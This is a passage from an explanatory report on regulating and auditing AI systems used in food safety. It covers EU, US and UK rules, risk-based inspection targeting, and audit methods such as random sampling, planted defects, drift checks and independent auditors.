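| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Covers a supermarket's recipe bot, but not a factory camera |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Does not list food inspection or targeting |
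| High-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Could cover a retort's safety controller |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that predate these dates | 2 August 2030 | Relevant only if the system is high-risk |

Other high-risk systems put on the market before the rules apply to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

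The literacy requirement is the only one in the table that clearly applies to the sauce factory, and it is weak. Since July, companies have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Rules for AI that chooses whom to inspect

Food agencies have their own legal obligations when they use a model to help choose which businesses to inspect. Regulation 2017/625, which has applied in the EU since December 2019, requires authorities to inspect all food businesses "regularly, on a risk basis and with appropriate frequency". Authorities must consider the hazards in the food, the business's past record, how reliable its own checks are, and any sign that it is breaking the rules. A model trained only on past violations covers just the past record, so an authority that relied on it alone would have trouble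 showing that it had considered the other factors.

The regulation also requires authorities to have themselves audited, but it doesn't require them to validate a targeting model. It may soon change, because a proposal described in the UK government's *EM on food and feed safety requirements* would amend both this regulation and the hygiene regulation.

The July amendment to the AI Act helps with one problem from the restaurant cases. A new Article 4a lets agencies process sensitive personal data, such as the ethnic origin of a café's owner, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in an inspection feedback loop. An agency could use this power to test whether a model unfairly targets owners from one group. But the European Union made this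 check optional for systems that aren't high-risk.

In the United States, the Food Safety Modernization Act limits how long a risk ranking can delay an inspection. FDA must inspect high-risk domestic facilities at least once every three years and others at least once every five. A factory that a model wrongly rates as safe should still get an inspection within five years, if FDA has enough staff to keep to the schedule.

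White House rules on agencies' use of AI add further requirements, at least on paper. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave agencies a year to start testing "high-impact" AI before use, assessing its effects, monitoring it and providing human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure is high-impact, and gives food safety mechanisms as an example.

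FDA's import models are a borderline case. They advise port staff, who still choose what to sample, so FDA could argue that the prediction isn't the principal basis for the decision. That argument is weaker if staff nearly always follow the model, or if the agency uses low scores to decide what not to sample. PREDICT's output is much more decisive because it can let a shipment through without anyone at FDA looking at it. But the memorandum's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by people, and PREDICT is essentially a rules engine. The requirements may therefore apply to the newer models, which only advise, but not to PREDICT, which has more power to act alone.

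An agency can also waive a requirement or decide in writing that a presumed high-impact use doesn't meet the definition. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, not a city like Chicago or the sauce factory, and it doesn't give a person who falls ill a right to sue.

### Who has to be told

Customers have no general right to know that AI checked their food. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious. It also requires disclosure of deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. These rules don't apply to a camera that only accepts or rejects jars, because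 it doesn't converse with people or generate content. Food labeling law in the EU, the US and the UK doesn't require the factory to disclose the camera either.

Inspectors have better access to information. A US factory that uses the camera as a preventive control must keep its validation records and show them to FDA on request. In the EU and the UK, businesses have to show the authorities that they follow HACCP. Under the slaughterhouse amendment, companies would have to make the camera's data available to the authorities, though not to the public.

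Disclosure by public bodies varies more. US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with some exceptions. UK government policy, rather than statute, requires departments and many other public bodies to publish a record of algorithmic tools that affect the public, as the Food Standards Agency did for its hygiene rating tool. The policy only encourages local councils to do so. EU food authorities must report each year on how they organize their inspections, but Regulation 2017/625 doesn't mention algorithms. EU or UK data protection law may entitle the owner of a one-person food business to learn that an agency has profiled them.

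### When the rule is itself a proxy

The FSA Science Council concluded that existing UK food regulations are "sufficiently robust to encompass the use of currently known AI systems". That is reasonable for liability, because a rule against unsafe food applies however the food was inspected. But the council had little evidence from large-scale use, and it expected that validation standards, data governance and liability might need attention later.

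Food law also contains many narrower rules that rely on proxies, and they can fail in the same way an AI's objective can. LawAI gives the example of a 1992 American law on home music recording. Congress wrote it for digital tape recorders and excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the law didn't cover the device, and the law was obsolete within six years.

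EU law required meat inspectors to make certain cuts in carcasses and feel certain organs. These procedures can spread bacteria, so an inspector could follow the law fully and leave the meat more contaminated. In 2025 the EU changed the rules so that, when there are signs of a possible risk, inspectors carry out only the additional procedures relevant to that risk.

Records are the most common proxy in food law. HACCP rules require factories to document their controls, because an inspector who visits once a year can't watch every batch. A complete temperature log is good evidence of safe cooking if someone measured the temperatures, but not if someone filled it in at the end of the shift. The applesauce importer also had audit records, but they didn't cover lead.

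Generative AI could make records less reliable by making good ones easy to produce. One of the FSA Science Council's four case studies covered AI that prepares the documents a factory submits for certification, and workshop participants warned that such tools could hide weaknesses in badly managed businesses. Messy plants have tended to have messy paperwork, which gave auditors a clue. Auditors would lose that clue if software wrote a flawless hazard analysis for every plant. The council did not report a case of this happening.

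The ban on selling unsafe food limits the damage, because a contaminated batch is illegal even if its records are perfect. But the ban is usually enforced after someone finds the contamination. Until then, inspectors and courts rely heavily on paperwork, as does a British company that wants to prove due diligence.

FDA's traceability rule requires companies that handle certain listed foods, including leafy greens, soft cheeses and shell eggs, to record a lot code and other details at set points in the supply chain. They must give the records to FDA within 24 hours of a request, or within a reasonable time that FDA has agreed to. The original compliance date was January 20, 2026, but FDA moved to delay it by 30 months, and Congress told FDA not to enforce the rule before July 20, 2028.

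The rule doesn't require anyone to show that the food is safe, and it doesn't need to, because its purpose is to speed up investigations. Its weakness is that it covers only listed foods, which FDA chose by scoring known risks, such as past outbreaks and how easily bacteria grow in each food. Neither cinnamon nor infant formula is on the list. If a new hazard appeared in an unlisted food, investigators would have to rely on the older requirement that companies record their immediate suppliers and customers, and trace the food one company at a time.

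The AI Act's definition of high-risk AI also relies on a proxy, because a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. A vendor could avoid the first test for a safety component by selling the glass detector as a tool for "quality grading". The second test concerns the consequences of failure, which makes it harder to avoid the definition altogether. LawAI recommends that legislators use fewer proxies, state a rule's purpose in its text and review it often.

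The Food and Agriculture Organization published similar advice for food agencies in 2025, in guidance by van Meer and colleagues. They urge agencies to identify the problem before choosing an AI tool, to check that suitable data exist, and to spend time generating good data if they don't. For an agency worried about lead in spices, that could mean paying for several years of random laboratory tests before training any model. The guidance isn't binding, the organization doesn't necessarily share the views in it, and its literature survey stops in April 2024, before the EU published the AI Act.

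## How to audit a system for the hazards it does not measure

To find out what an AI system misses, a company or agency needs evidence from outside the system's own records. For a targeting model, this means inspection results from shipments or restaurants it ranked low. For a camera on a production line, it means testing the camera on items whose true condition is already known. An audit also has to look for hazards that nobody trained the system to find.

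### A random sample of what the model passes

Suppose a border agency receives 10,000 shipments of one food a year and has a model that ranks them by risk. It could audit the model like this:

1. Inspectors examine the 500 highest-ranked shipments as usual.
2. A computer draws 300 shipments at random from the other 9,500, and staff may not swap any of them for more convenient ones.
3. The laboratory runs the same tests on both groups without knowing which group a sample came from.
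4. The agency uses the violation rate among the 300 to estimate how many bad shipments the model missed.

If all 300 are clean, some of the rest may still be bad. When a share *p* of shipments is bad, the chance of drawing 300 good ones is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 1%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, there could still be about 95 bad shipments among the 9,500 after a clean sample. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean results the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*.

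Now suppose inspectors find 40 violations among the top 500 and three among the random 300. The model's hit rate is 8%, compared with 1% for the random sample. But 1% of the 9,500 shipments it didn't choose is 95, so it caught only 40 of about 135 bad shipments, or 30%. Because this estimate rests on just three violations, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 275, and the model may have caught between 13% and 67% of the bad shipments.

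The random draw solves the problem of selective labels only for hazards the laboratory tests for. It would miss radioactive shrimp, for example, if the laboratory tested only for antibiotics. An agency should therefore send part of the random sample for a much wider range of tests, including some for hazards that none of its models cover. Because these tests are expensive, it makes sense to run them on a small sample.

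A test that often misses contamination also weakens the conclusion. Testing 60 bars from the contaminated batch of chocolate found the Salmonella only 45% of the time. At that detection rate, 300 clean shipments would be consistent with a contamination rate as high as 2.2%, or about 211 of the 9,500 shipments.

In FDA's seafood pilot, staff were to help choose which shipments to sample from those that neither system had flagged. They may well find more violations that way than a random draw would. But nobody knows what chance each shipment had of entering the sample, so the results can't give a reliable estimate of violations among the shipments left out.

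### Weighting the results for training

The border agency will want to train its next model on all 800 results. If it simply pools them, 43 of 800 shipments are bad, a rate of 5.4%, because the pool contains far too many high-ranked shipments. The standard correction is to divide each result by the chance that the shipment had of being in the sample. Each of the top 500 was certain to be there and gets a weight of 1. Each of the random 300 had a chance of 300/9,500 and gets a weight of 31.7, since it stands for itself and about 31 shipments that nobody opened. The estimated rate is then

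(40 × 1 + 3 × 31.7) / 10,000 ≈ 1.35%

The US tax agency has long sampled this way. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes a research program in which the agency audited roughly 13,000 to 15,000 tax returns a year between 2006 and 2011. The agency uses these audits both to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train the model that selects returns for ordinary audits. It never uses the ordinary audits for either purpose, which keeps the feedback loop out of its data. In 2006, the average correction in the research sample was $2,258 before weighting and $964 after it, so leaving out the weights would have more than doubled the estimate.

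Large weights magnify laboratory errors. One mistake among the random 300 counts as 32 bad shipments when the next model is trained. Developers can cap the weights, which makes the model more stable but brings back some of the bias.

An agency can also build some randomness into the ranking itself. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a study of insurance claims, shows that if investigators always choose the most suspicious claims, a model's predictions of fraud can stay wrong however many claims it learns from. It proposes drawing claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk. A shipment with a predicted risk of 8% would then be eight times as likely to be inspected as one with a risk of 1%. This finds more violations than a purely random draw. But if the model assigns almost no risk to shipments with a new hazard, inspectors will almost never see them,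 so the agency should also set a minimum chance of inspection for every shipment.

### How many random inspections are enough

Most random inspections send scarce staff to safe sites, which is the main objection to them. Suppose the border agency had instead used its extra 300 inspections on the next 300 shipments in the ranking and found 12 violations. The random sample found three, so in that case the audit led the agency to catch nine fewer violations that year.

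*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises a similar objection, that a random check of card payments may fall on one the model has already classified with high confidence. It describes checking the cases the model is least sure about instead. This often improves a model more efficiently, but it is a poor way to audit one because it skips the model's confident mistakes. For example, a model could very confidently give a low risk score to a restaurant with spotless floors and an infected cook. The study also describes a mixture of mostly uncertain cases and an occasional random one.

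The number of random inspections an agency needs depends on what it wants to learn. The first three rows of the table assume that inspectors find no violations, and every row assumes that the test is reliable.

| Purpose (at 95% confidence) | Random inspections needed |
|---|---|
| Rule out a violation rate above 5% | 59 |
| Rule out a rate above 1% | 299 |
| Rule out a rate above 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Measure a rate of about 2% to within half a percentage point | about 3,000 |
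| Have an 80% chance of noticing that a rate has doubled from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 in each year |

The required sample size hardly changes with the number of shipments. A sample of 299 rules out a rate above 1% among 10,000 shipments or 10 million, so random sampling takes up a much smaller share of a large agency's sampling than a small one's. FDA collected more than 25,000 samples in fiscal 2025, and 300 of those would be 1.2%. Those 300 would be enough to detect a serious failure in a single model across all the food it covers. If FDA wanted a separate answer for each of ten product groups, it would need 3,000 samples, or 12%. Even that seems reasonable if the agency plans to use low scores as a reason not to sample.

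A regulator with 100 inspections a year would need three years to reach 299, even if it did nothing else. It could more realistically make 20 random visits a year and pool three years of results, which is enough to rule out a rate above 5% if conditions haven't changed much. Neighboring regulators could also share their results if their inspectors apply similar standards.

Random visits have a second benefit, because a plant manager can't avoid them by repairing the tiles that the model looks for.

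### Planted defects

Random sampling works badly for very rare hazards. If one jar of pasta sauce in a million contains glass, a factory could open thousands of the jars its camera passed and learn almost nothing. Planting glass is much quicker. Staff put fragments in marked jars, send the jars down the line among ordinary ones without warning the operators, and count how many the camera rejects.

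If the camera catches 59 out of 59 fragments, the factory can be 95% confident that the camera detects at least 95% of such fragments. A camera that detected exactly 95% would catch all 59 about 4.8% of the time, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048. To support a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, the camera has to catch 299 out of 299.

The factory must fix the number of jars before it starts. It may plan to allow one miss, but then it needs 93 jars instead of 59 for the 95% standard. It can't repeat the 59-jar test until the camera passes, because a camera that detects exactly 95% has a 22% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

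The test uses some line time and sauce. It also creates a hazard, because staff have to recover every marked jar, including any the camera misses.

The result holds only for defects like the planted ones. If all 59 fragments were large and clear and lay near the lid, the test provides no evidence about a small green splinter at the bottom. Testing six combinations of size, color and position to the same standard takes 354 jars. This method also can't test for defects nobody has thought of. A Chinese dairy that checked its protein test in 2007 with watered-down milk would have got perfect results and still accepted milk with melamine in it.

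Auditors can use the same method on software that reads documents. Participants in the UK workshop on AI in food safety warned that such tools could accept falsified or incomplete records, according to the FSA Science Council. To test this, an auditor could submit a temperature log with the same reading every hour for a month, or a certificate for the wrong product, and see whether the software flags it.

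Bacteria are harder to plant, since no factory should bring live Salmonella onto its line. Laboratories add it to samples instead, and they have to copy real conditions closely. FSIS's old Salmonella test might well have passed if technicians had added bacteria to clean liquid, because the problem came from sanitizer dripping off real carcasses into the samples.

### Validation before installation and checks after it

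Food businesses already know how to validate an oven or a metal detector. Muriki argues in *Trust, but verify* that AI doing the job of a critical control point needs the same validation as any other. Before testing, the sauce factory would write down the smallest fragment the camera has to find and the detection rate it has to reach. It would then plant its fragments under the worst conditions that normally occur on the line, such as top speed and a lens at the end of a long shift. It would also decide in advance what happens to the sauce if the camera fails, as it would for an oven that ran too cool.

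The FSA Science Council adds that suppliers and food businesses should validate a tool on real business data rather than experimental or hypothetical examples. Many available systems come from other industries, and their developers may not have had food safety in mind. The law requires validation only for some uses, so a careful buyer would write it into the contract and require notice of every software update.

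Some companies aren't ready to run such a system. *Are You AI-Ready?* (Zoellner and Miller, 2026) offers a free spreadsheet, FoodSAFE-AI, for checking whether a company is ready. The company scores 32 statements on a four-point scale, covering its management's support and definition of the problem, its data and computing, and its food safety program. The tool compares the scores with four stages of automation, from gathering information to acting on it without a person. It takes little effort to use and could stop a company from automating decisions based on bad records. But it assesses the company, not the AI system, so a company with top scores could still install a camera that misses most of the glass.

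Validation also goes out of date. The FSA Science Council recommends that the Food Standards Agency track error rates, drift alerts and how often people override the AI. It also recommends logs that separate the AI's output from the human decision, which are needed to count the overrides.

A simple check for drift uses numbers the factory already has. Suppose the camera inspects 10,000 jars a day and usually rejects 2%, or 200. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so chance alone should keep the daily total between about 158 and 242 on nearly every day. If the camera rejects 260 jars in a day, something has probably changed, such as the lens, the jars or the filling machine. The check can't detect a loss of sensitivity to something rare, such as green splinters, because the daily total would barely change. Repeating the planted test every month would catch that.

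Overrides are harder to interpret. If staff used to overrule the camera on 8% of its alarms and now do so on 1%, the camera may have improved or the staff may have stopped looking. A supervisor can find out by planting a few wrong outputs and counting how many the staff correct. For a targeting model, the important cases are the sites that inspectors skipped. In Boston, a second team could have checked whether inspectors were right to ignore the algorithms by inspecting a random sample of the restaurants they skipped.

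### Two inspectors, one kitchen

When inspectors' citations are the labels, an audit also has to measure how much inspectors differ in what they cite. The most direct way is to send two inspectors to the same randomly chosen kitchens. They should visit separately, since the presence of an expert changed what meat inspectors recorded in Denmark. The visits should be on the same day if possible and in random order, because an owner may fix a problem after the first one.

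Suppose inspectors A and B each visit the same 100 kitchens.

| | B cites a violation | B cites nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A cites a violation** | 8 | 22 |
| **A cites nothing** | 2 | 68 |

Inspector A cites 30 kitchens and inspector B cites ten. Only the 24 kitchens they disagree on matter for comparing them, and A alone cites 22 of those while B alone cites two. If the inspectors were equally strict, the disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 28,000 times. The regulator can retrain the inspectors, or correct for the difference before it trains a model on their records.

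The same table gives a rough estimate of how many kitchens with violations both inspectors missed. B cited eight of the 30 kitchens that A cited, or 27%. If the ten kitchens B cited are also 27% of all the kitchens with violations, there should be about 37 or 38 such kitchens. The inspectors found 32 between them, which leaves five or six that neither cited. This assumes that all the citations were correct and that the inspectors' mistakes were unrelated. If some violations are hard for anyone to see, the true number is higher.

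The method requires an extra visit for each pair, but 100 extra visits are few for a city that makes thousands of inspections. The results can't show which inspector is right, since A might be too strict or B might be careless. Leaving a temperature recorder in the refrigerator for a week would help settle that, at least for temperature violations.

### Checking scores against illness

These systems are all meant to prevent illness, so an agency should also compare its scores with actual cases of illness. It saves each site's score at the start of the year so that nobody can adjust it later. At the end of the year, it looks up the scores of the sites that investigators traced illnesses to. It also has to allow for each site's size, because a plant that feeds a million people will cause more illness than a village butcher with the same hygiene.

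Suppose investigators trace ten outbreaks to ten plants, and the model had put one plant in five in its high-risk group. A model that chose plants at random would have flagged two of the ten on average. If the real model flagged four, that could easily be luck, since a random one would flag at least four about 12% of the time. Five would be more convincing, since a random model would flag at least five only about 3% of the time. Most agencies would need several years to collect enough outbreaks for a firm answer.

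Illness data can reveal a hazard that no model covers. In the summer of 2026, iceberg lettuce from a processor in Mexico carried Cyclospora, a parasite that causes long-lasting diarrhea, to at least 12,883 people in the United States. CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026) reports at least 570 hospital stays and two deaths. None of the four import models that FDA described in 2023 covered parasites, so an audit limited to their hazards would have missed the contamination.

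Most foodborne illness never reaches the records. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many people fall ill for each case that a laboratory confirms. The figure is 1.7 for severe Listeria infections, about 39 for Salmonella and 53 for Campylobacter. If a shipment gives 200 people Salmonella, laboratories will confirm about five cases. If those five people live in four states, the connection may go unnoticed. An agency that compared its scores with confirmed cases alone would give far too much weight to Listeria and far too little to Campylobacter.

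Genetic sequencing helps connect scattered cases. CDC's *Multistate Foodborne Outbreaks* explains that laboratories read the DNA of bacteria from patients and add it to PulseNet, a national network used to find people who fell ill with the same strain at about the same time. If the strain also matches bacteria from a food plant, the agency has strong evidence of where the illness came from and can look up the score it had given that plant.

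FSIS will soon collect more of the samples that make such matches possible. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that from January 2027, inspectors will take four swabs whenever they sample ready-to-eat meat, two from surfaces that touch food and two from surfaces that don't. The laboratory will sequence any *Listeria monocytogenes*, the species that makes people ill, and compare it with strains from reported illnesses. Until now, specialist officers have usually taken such swabs at irregular intervals. Regular swabbing should make the data less dependent on where officers already suspected a problem. FSIS hasn't published the results of its pilot.

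The swabs can't help if nobody acts on the results. FSIS made these changes after a deadly Listeria outbreak in 2024 that investigators traced to Boar's Head deli meat. Inspectors had repeatedly recorded violations at the plant, but the problems remained.

Outcome checks are also slow. Linking an illness to an outbreak usually takes three to four weeks, according to CDC's *Foodborne Outbreak Investigation Timeline*. In its example, a person eats contaminated food on day 1, feels sick on day 3 and sees a doctor on day 5. The clinic's laboratory identifies the bacterium on day 9, a public health laboratory sequences it by day 21, and CDC finds the match on day 23. Cyclospora cases can take up to six weeks to reach CDC. On July 23, Food Safety Magazine put CDC's count of confirmed Cyclospora cases at 4,173, while Michigan alone was reporting 7,171. Auditors can therefore use illness data to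 check how good past scores were, but the data come too late to stop a current shipment.

The United States has also cut back one of its best sources of such data. FoodNet is a surveillance network covering about 16% of the population. Its staff routinely contact more than 700 laboratories to check that they report every case. Since July 2025, its ten states have had to report only Salmonella and one group of dangerous *E. coli*, according to CDC's *About FoodNet*. Reporting is now optional for six other pathogens, including Listeria, Campylobacter and Cyclospora. CDC says other systems also track these infections. CIDRAP News' *CDC cuts back foodborne illness surveillance program* cites a report that CDC's talking points suggested a lack of federal funding was the reason for the cut.

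*Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Worse Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* (Wells and Armour, 2026) reports that, according to food safety experts, the FoodNet change and other federal cuts have made outbreaks harder to detect and stop. CDC replies that FoodNet was never designed to detect outbreaks and that the systems that do haven't changed. There is no clear evidence that the FoodNet change delayed the response to the lettuce outbreak. Other surveillance did record the surge. CDC's *Cyclospora Case Data* (2026) lists 20,996 US cases from May to August, compared with 1,180 in the same months of 2025.

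The loss is serious for auditing, though, because FoodNet's strength was counting cases the same way every year. Suppose FSIS adopted a new model for choosing poultry plants to inspect, and reported Campylobacter cases then fell by 10%. If some states had stopped reporting, nobody could tell whether the model had worked. Scallan Walter and colleagues also relied on FoodNet data to estimate how many Campylobacter cases go unconfirmed, and their estimate will become harder to update.

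### Who pays the auditor

An audit is worth little if the auditor has a reason to be lenient. American supermarkets often require their suppliers to pass a private food safety audit, and the supplier usually pays for it. In July 2011, one such auditor gave Jensen Farms, a Colorado melon grower, a score of 96% and a "superior" rating. A few weeks later, the farm's cantaloupes caused a Listeria outbreak that killed at least 30 people, as CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) reports. Of the 39 samples the FDA took at the farm, 13 contained Listeria.

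The auditor had noticed that the farm washed its melons without disinfectant, which FDA later named as a probable cause of the contamination. But the score measured compliance with basic industry standards, so a farm lost no points for ignoring FDA's guidance. The head of the auditing company told congressional investigators that pushing clients toward best practice would have made the company "a rogue element". This was a specification failure without any software, since the auditor applied scoring rules that left out the hazard.

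Other companies also received high audit scores shortly before outbreaks. Auditors had rated facilities run by the Peanut Corporation of America and the egg producer Wright County Egg "superior", according to Supermarket News. In August 2013, the company behind the Jensen audit gave Ratto Bros., a California farm, a score of more than 95%. Two months later, at least 33 people fell ill with *E. coli*, most likely from romaine lettuce the farm distributed, according to Food Safety News' *Auditor Gave Positive Food Safety Reviews to Farms Later Linked to Outbreaks* (2014).

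These cases don't establish that audit scores are useless, because if nearly every farm gets 95%, nearly every farm with an outbreak will have had 95% too. Testing whether the scores are useful would require comparing outbreak rates at farms with high and low scores. But a score that nearly every farm gets would not help a buyer choose between them. David Acheson, a former FDA official, described a reason for high marks in KUNC's *Little Accountability in Food Safety Audits* (2012). If he failed a client, he said, "there's no way they're going to invite me back next year."

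The best evidence that payment affects honesty comes from factory pollution in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the state of Gujarat, where plants choose and pay their own auditors. For a randomly selected half of the plants, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
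- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the real cost of taking measurements.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely placed a plant within the legal limit. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants in the new system than at their ordinary clients, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, also cut their pollution. Gujarat already penalized dishonest auditors and barred auditors from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but those rules had not been enough to prevent false reporting.

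Because all four changes were made at once, the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. Rechecking readings probably matters a good deal, though. If an auditor falsifies 29% of readings and an agency rechecks a random 20%, there is a 95% chance that the agency rechecks at least one false reading out of 50 readings.

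A food agency could apply the same design to AI. It could assign a laboratory to test each vendor's camera, fund the tests with a levy on all vendors, and have a second laboratory repeat one test in five. Vendors would pay more than they do for a lenient test.

Unpaid outsiders can also provide an independent audit. Because Chicago published its code, two research groups were able to find the inspector effect at almost no cost to the city. An agency that can't publish its code can publish a description of the system instead. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) estimates that writing one takes three to five hours once staff have gathered the information. Outsiders can't test a system from a description, but it could list the hazards the system does not cover, which would give them somewhere to start.

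The UK guidance suggests leaving out some of a system's technical design, because publishing too much detail can help people game it. It makes sense to withhold the exact weights in a targeting model. But an agency can safely publish the results of its random sample, because knowing a past violation rate doesn't help a business avoid being selected for the next sample.
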